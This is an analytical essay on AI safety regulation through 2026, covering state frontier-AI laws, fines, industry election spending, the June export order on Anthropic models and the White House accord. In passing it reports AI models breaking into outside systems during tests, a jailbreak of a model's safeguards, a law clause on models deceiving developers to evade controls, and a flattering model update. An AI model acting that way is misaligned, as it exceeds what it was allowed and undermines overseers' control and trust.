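In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. State attorneys general and a group of Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, but abandoned the deal because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

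The Senate was less united than the result suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost. Many opponents of the ban wanted to protect children, artists or states' rights, and had shown little interest in frontier models. But the vote mattered to frontier developers because it left states free to regulate AI when Congress would not. Public opinion probably helped defeat the ban, since few senators would have wanted to defend blocking popular laws. The industry's allies tried again that autumn and failed. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

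Polls found that most Californians supported SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by technology companies and investors. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used their report to write a narrower bill, SB 53, which relied mostly on disclosure requirements. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

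New York's law followed a similar path. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The public favoured regulation throughout, so its support can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the next. The second bill would cost companies less, and a leading developer supported it. This fits what researchers found in other industries, where campaigns did better when their demands would cost companies little. Public support made it worthwhile for legislators to keep trying after the veto, but governors and companies had more influence over what the laws contained.

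### Money and votes in the 2026 elections

Besides lobbying, the industry spent money on elections. In August 2025 a network of super PACs called Leading the Future started with about $100 million. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give the money to candidates.) The network favors light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

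A rival network, Public First, supports stricter safeguards, but it has also received money from the AI industry. Much of the fight over AI regulation was therefore between people who had made their money from AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

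AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. They spent the most on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

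Lasher's win hardly suggests that voters rejected regulation, and Leading the Future's money did not produce a winner who opposes it. But other legislators saw that writing an AI safety law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Super PACs that copy this method from the cryptocurrency industry aim to frighten politicians who are not yet in difficult races. Election results do not show which bills those politicians were too afraid to introduce.

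After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest spend on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

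Combined figures for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs overstate the AI industry's defeat, because most of the money spent on losing candidates came from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side these super PACs backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, with $74.7 million spent on losing candidates. White (2026) later calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs had spent $58.6 million on three losing candidates.

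Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributed the win partly to anger about data centres. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) noted that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had begun restricting data centres that summer, lost his seat.

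How much the issue affected votes depends heavily on how pollsters asked. Lundry compared several surveys from the days around the election.

| Survey | What voters were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How important AI and data centres were to their vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centres were to their vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, all voters | Which issue mattered most | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 issues |
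| TrueDot, random half | How much candidates' positions on data centres influenced them | 57% a lot or some |
| TrueDot, other half | Whether those positions influenced them at all, and only then how much | 33% influenced |

TrueDot divided its sample at random, so the 24-point gap between the last two rows comes from the wording. Many people will say an issue had some influence if the question assumes that it mattered. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the experiment is fair and anybody could repeat it. Even the NBC result looks weaker beside others from the same poll, in which about 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living.

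Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argued that data centres mattered because they fed the wider anger about prices. It also reported that Democrats who mentioned data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. This is evidence against its argument, though candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to campaign on them. With Trump so unpopular, Democrats would probably have done well without the issue.

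The elections therefore gave companies a reason to expect more regulation, mostly of their buildings. This expectation raises R in the cost model, but only slightly for the measures that safety campaigners want. No poll from election week included a question about whether a candidate's view on testing models had changed anyone's vote.

### Attention and evidence

Some people distrust public opinion as a way to influence AI companies because public attention seems to follow whatever is most visible. Data centres went from popular to unpopular in about a year, and most voters probably had not studied them in that time. An availability cascade, which may have helped spread Coxon's warning, could also have turned people against data centres without their learning anything new.

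However, voters had evidence of their own. In a Consumer Reports survey that Lundry cites, about 80% of Americans who have lived in the same home for three years say their electricity bill has gone up. They may be wrong to blame data centres for all of the increase, but the higher bills are real. Voters also had evidence from the break-in at Hugging Face and from warnings by people who build the models, including Jacob Coxon's resignation. These highly visible events came before the rise in AI's importance to voters between August and October.

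The polls suggest that such events raise the priority people give to AI more than they change people's minds about its risks. About two-thirds of Americans thought AI was moving too fast both before and after that summer, but the share who wanted the government to treat it as a priority tripled in the same year.

Public opinion is a poor guide to which dangers companies should work on. A company that followed only public opinion would spend its safety budget on the most visible failures. Legislators who respond to the same opinion may restrict data centres and mistakenly believe that they have dealt with the dangers of AI.

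A wave of public interest can still be useful if somebody has a better proposal ready when it arrives. Los Angeles County could introduce its restaurant hygiene grades so quickly because inspectors were already scoring kitchens. Navigator Research found more people choosing AI as an issue in each of its surveys from December 2025 to October 2026, which looks steadier than interest driven by a single scandal. But less than a year of data can't show whether the interest will last, so it is hard to guess how much time there is to act.

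## What formal rules can do that pressure cannot

Pressure from staff and customers works only on companies whose staff and customers care. While Grok was undressing people in photographs, xAI's employees stayed quiet and Grok's downloads rose. A formal rule binds such a company as much as any other, and it stays in force after press coverage fades. But the AI safety laws that American states had passed by December 2026 mostly require companies to publish and report information, and the fines for breaking them are tiny compared with what the largest developers earn.

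### What the laws require

California's SB 53 makes part of a voluntary commitment legally binding. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, and a delay like that would now probably be illegal.

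New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will pay for the office's work. Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first.

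The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of the state laws. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
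|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish risk summaries for new models | Much the same, plus filing ownership details with the state | Much the same, plus an annual outside audit | Test models, reduce serious risks, keep models secure |
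| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and Illinois require a report within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in immediate danger. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks.

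None of the three states decides how safe a model has to be. Under SB 53, a company chooses its own danger thresholds and can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its pledge to pause, but it would stop a company from quietly ignoring a framework still on its website. Previously, no authority could punish a company for that alone.

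SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most kinds count only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe, as the law defines it, occurs. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without either, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have hurt anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly will have less to report.

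### How large the fines are

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. OpenAI had reached $20 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, or $1 million every 26 minutes. New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes of New York's law "modest".

In the cost model's invented example, a company that skipped a $60 million safety measure would lose $250 million if people found out, so the measure would pay for itself once the chance of detection passed 24%. Adding a $1 million fine that always followed detection would raise the loss to $251 million and barely change that threshold. If the company had annual revenue of $20 billion and detection always led to the EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue, the fine would be $600 million and the total loss $850 million. The measure would then be worth adopting once the chance of detection passed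 about 7%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the real threshold would be higher.

Earlier versions of the American laws had larger penalties. The bill that became SB 53 once allowed fines of up to $10 million, and New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares SB 53 with a stricter proposal under which fines could reach 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the first fine could have been $100 million.

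The penalties are also uncertain. Only a state's attorney general can seek them, and Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar private citizens from suing under their laws. An attorney general with a small staff and many other priorities would have to prove a violation against some of the richest companies in the world.

Still, several violations could bring several fines, and a lawsuit can also expose internal documents and give critics an official finding to quote. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* warns companies that breaking SB 53 could lose them goodwill among AI users as well as money. For the largest developers, that goodwill is probably worth far more than the fines, which makes disclosure the main thing these laws achieve.

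### The June order and the August letters

Two events in the summer of 2026 showed how much it matters whether officials can compel a company or only ask it. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was removing both models for everyone. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company argued that it could comply only by shutting the models off.

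Anthropic had to obey an order it disagreed with, and it lost its best products overnight while it was preparing to go public. Public pressure had never done anything like this to a frontier developer. The nearest case was OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, which it replaced with the previous week's version.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was built on Mythos 5, which is very good at finding flaws in software, and its safeguards were supposed to stop ordinary users from using that ability. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked only in a narrow case, that it had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any jailbreak. An official told Fox Business that the problem was how recklessly the company had responded to the issues (*Trump admin says Anthropic's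 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Outsiders can't tell who was right about the jailbreak, but the order was poorly suited to the danger. It restricted access by nationality, so its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a British hospital from doing so. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department could act within hours because it already had the power, but Congress had not designed that power for judging whether an AI model was safe.

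The department lifted the export controls on 30 June. In return, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the government, and help write standards for later models. These promises are vague, and a company that wanted its models back had a strong incentive to make them. But the government obtained them with less than three weeks of pressure, while the AI Whistleblower Initiative had campaigned longer just to get companies to publish a policy.

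On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, after a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left the test environment connected to the internet. On 10 August Casar (2026) and 21 other members of Congress sent Dario Amodei 17 questions and asked him to publish the detailed logs of what the models had done.

Anthropic answered on the deadline, 24 August, but did not release the logs. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. One unanswered question was how often in the past year a model in use inside Anthropic had acted outside its permitted environment.

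The letters did produce some information. Casar learned from the reply that the earliest break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began checking its records only two days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and agreed to an independent review by METR. A journalist might have obtained the same information by asking, though perhaps not as quickly.

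Anthropic could have had good reasons to withhold the logs, since they might help others repeat the attacks. But that is an argument for showing them to officials in private, and it doesn't explain why the company would not give a count of similar incidents. The members who signed were Democrats, whose party was in the minority, so they could not order Anthropic to answer. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company that refuses a formal request for information.

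California's SB 53 would not have given Casar the logs either. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but the state must keep these summaries confidential. The law gives officials no general right to inspect a company's records.

### The White House accord

A third kind of arrangement falls between a promise and a law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that they accepted:

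- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire its auditor and publish a plan for its controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

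These deadlines make part of the accord easy to check. On 1 January anybody can ask each company who its auditor is, just as anybody could see in February 2025 which companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The promise about directors is weaker still, because the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

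Illinois's law is much more specific about audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The state can also ask for the full report. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, in which both are investing heavily, could count as hiring an outside evaluator under the accord, but it is doubtful that Accenture would be independent enough under Illinois's law.

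The accord has two advantages over an ordinary promise. Six competitors accepted the same terms, so none has to worry that it alone is paying for an auditor. They also made the promise to a government that had taken two models off the market in June. A company that ignored the deadlines would not be breaking the law, but it could reasonably fear what officials might do next. That fear depends on who is in office and what they care about. An administration that lost interest in the accord could let the deadlines pass without telling anyone.

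### Why it matters that rivals are bound too

The hypothetical example of two companies deciding whether to race shows what a shared rule can add. The table gives each company's profit in billions of dollars.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 12, B 12 | A 4, B 15 |
| **A races** | A 15, B 4 | A 10, B 10 |

Both companies would prefer that neither raced than that both did, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.

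Pressure on only one company can leave that company worse off. Suppose A's customers and staff would punish it severely for racing, while B's wouldn't mind. A becomes careful, B keeps racing, and they end up in the top right corner, where A earns 4 and B earns 15. A has lost most of its profit, and B leads the industry. AI companies that want to drop a safety promise usually describe this outcome.

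Now suppose a law imposes a certain penalty of $7 billion on any company that races.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 12, B 12 | A 4, B 8 |
| **A races** | A 8, B 4 | A 3, B 3 |

A company now earns more by being careful whatever the other company does. It earns $12 billion rather than $8 billion if the other is careful, and $4 billion rather than $3 billion if the other is not. If both are careful, neither pays the penalty and each earns $2 billion more than before the law. A company can therefore sincerely want a law that forces it to do something it would not do alone.

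To work this way, the penalty has to be more than the $6 billion a company gains by racing against a rival that races. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the penalty has to be more than $12 billion. California's $1 million penalty would change nothing in this example, and a penalty of 3% of $20 billion would be $600 million, a tenth of the $6 billion needed even if the company were certain to be caught. An order to withdraw a model is a much stronger threat, because a company cannot profit from racing to build a model it is not allowed to sell.

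If the penalty is between $3 billion and $6 billion, A still does best by racing if B races, but it does best by being careful if it knows that B is careful too. Disclosure is valuable in this range because regular audits can show each company that the other is keeping to the rules. A penalty too small to make a company careful regardless of what its rival does can then be enough to keep both careful.

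Leaders of the largest companies say they want common rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in the summer of 2026 that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all written proposals for outside testing of frontier models. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release. Hassabis preferred a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Altman suggested an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries.

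An American rule would not bind a Chinese developer unless the developer sold its models in the United States. The EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model offered in Europe, wherever the company offering it is based, but not to a model that a foreign company uses only at home. A law that binds one developer but not another has the same problem as pressure on only one developer.

### The case against relying on rules

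Making a law takes a long time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but companies will not have to obey it until January 2027, and Illinois's audits begin a year after that. On 3 September 2026 the main sponsors of the three state laws admitted in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked the companies to start negotiating their own limits on the pace of development immediately, with outsiders checking that they kept to them, but said this should not replace legislation. Even the people who wrote the strongest laws in the country turned to voluntary action three months after the June order.

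Companies also influence the rules. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum fine by 90% and removed protection for contractors who blow the whistle, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. They also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and took risk assessments for internal models out of public view. In Illinois, changes to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and confidential information, and lawmakers delayed the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported.

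Not all of this is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Auditors need clear instructions, and publishing a company's security secrets would make nobody safer. A law that companies can comply with is also more likely to survive. But only the companies know how much a duty would cost them, so legislators who depend on their advice will struggle to tell practical objections from self-serving ones. Axios mentioned a related fear that large companies with plenty of lawyers could cope with certification but start-ups could not.

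A new government can undo what the previous one set up. Trump abolished a federal safety review soon after returning to office and brought back a voluntary version 17 months later, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A draft of the new order set a voluntary period of 90 days for the government to examine companies' most advanced models before release. After the industry objected, the final order, signed in June 2026, shortened the period to 30 days.

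State laws are at risk as well. Trump threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* noted that New York enacted its law anyway. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a single act of Congress could end most of what California requires. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, but a later vote could go the other way.

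The strongest objection is that governments sometimes punish caution. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models, and that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by warning so loudly about Mythos. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote, "Eventually a government takes you at your word." If officials restrict the models whose makers are frank about the dangers, other companies will learn to say less about the dangers of their own.

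The order may not have been aimed at Anthropic in particular, since later that month the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). But Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, and outsiders could not tell what standard either model had failed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework it uses to review frontier models, arguing that the public has to be able to oversee the government as well. When a rule is secret, companies have little idea what they should do to be safe, and voters have no way to notice if officials are using it to retaliate against companies.

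Anthropic said of the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious interest in saying so at the time, but this is a reasonable description of what was missing.

### How rules and pressure feed each other

Disclosure laws need public pressure to have much effect, because their fines are so small. SB 53 requires a company that weakens its framework to publish its reasons, but it does not require the state to judge them. Journalists, the groups that publish scorecards, and the company's own staff can do that. The published summaries of Illinois's audits should be more useful to them than anything in the voluntary frameworks, because an outsider will have checked the company's claims.

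California has made it harder than necessary for customers and employees to put pressure on individual AI companies. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries it must produce from January 2027 will be anonymised. By contrast, the register of toxic releases that researchers used to study chemical companies named each plant. Voters would learn something about the industry from a report that five unnamed developers had eight incidents, but customers wouldn't know which companies to leave, and employees wouldn't know whether to question their own managers. Some details need to stay secret for security, but usually not the company's name.

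Pressure also leads to rules. The accord's language about models that break into other systems followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their own models had done so. Public alarm gave officials a reason to ask for auditors, and gave companies a reason to agree before Congress wrote something stricter. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory of self-regulation would have predicted this. The risk is that the accord will satisfy enough people to take the place of a law that would have bound the companies for longer.

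Elections can also give lawmakers the power to demand what they could previously only request. In 2026, Democrats in Congress could only write letters to Anthropic and OpenAI, but their party won control of Congress that November. From January it will run the committees, which can issue subpoenas, and a company that receives one will find it much harder to omit the logs from its reply.
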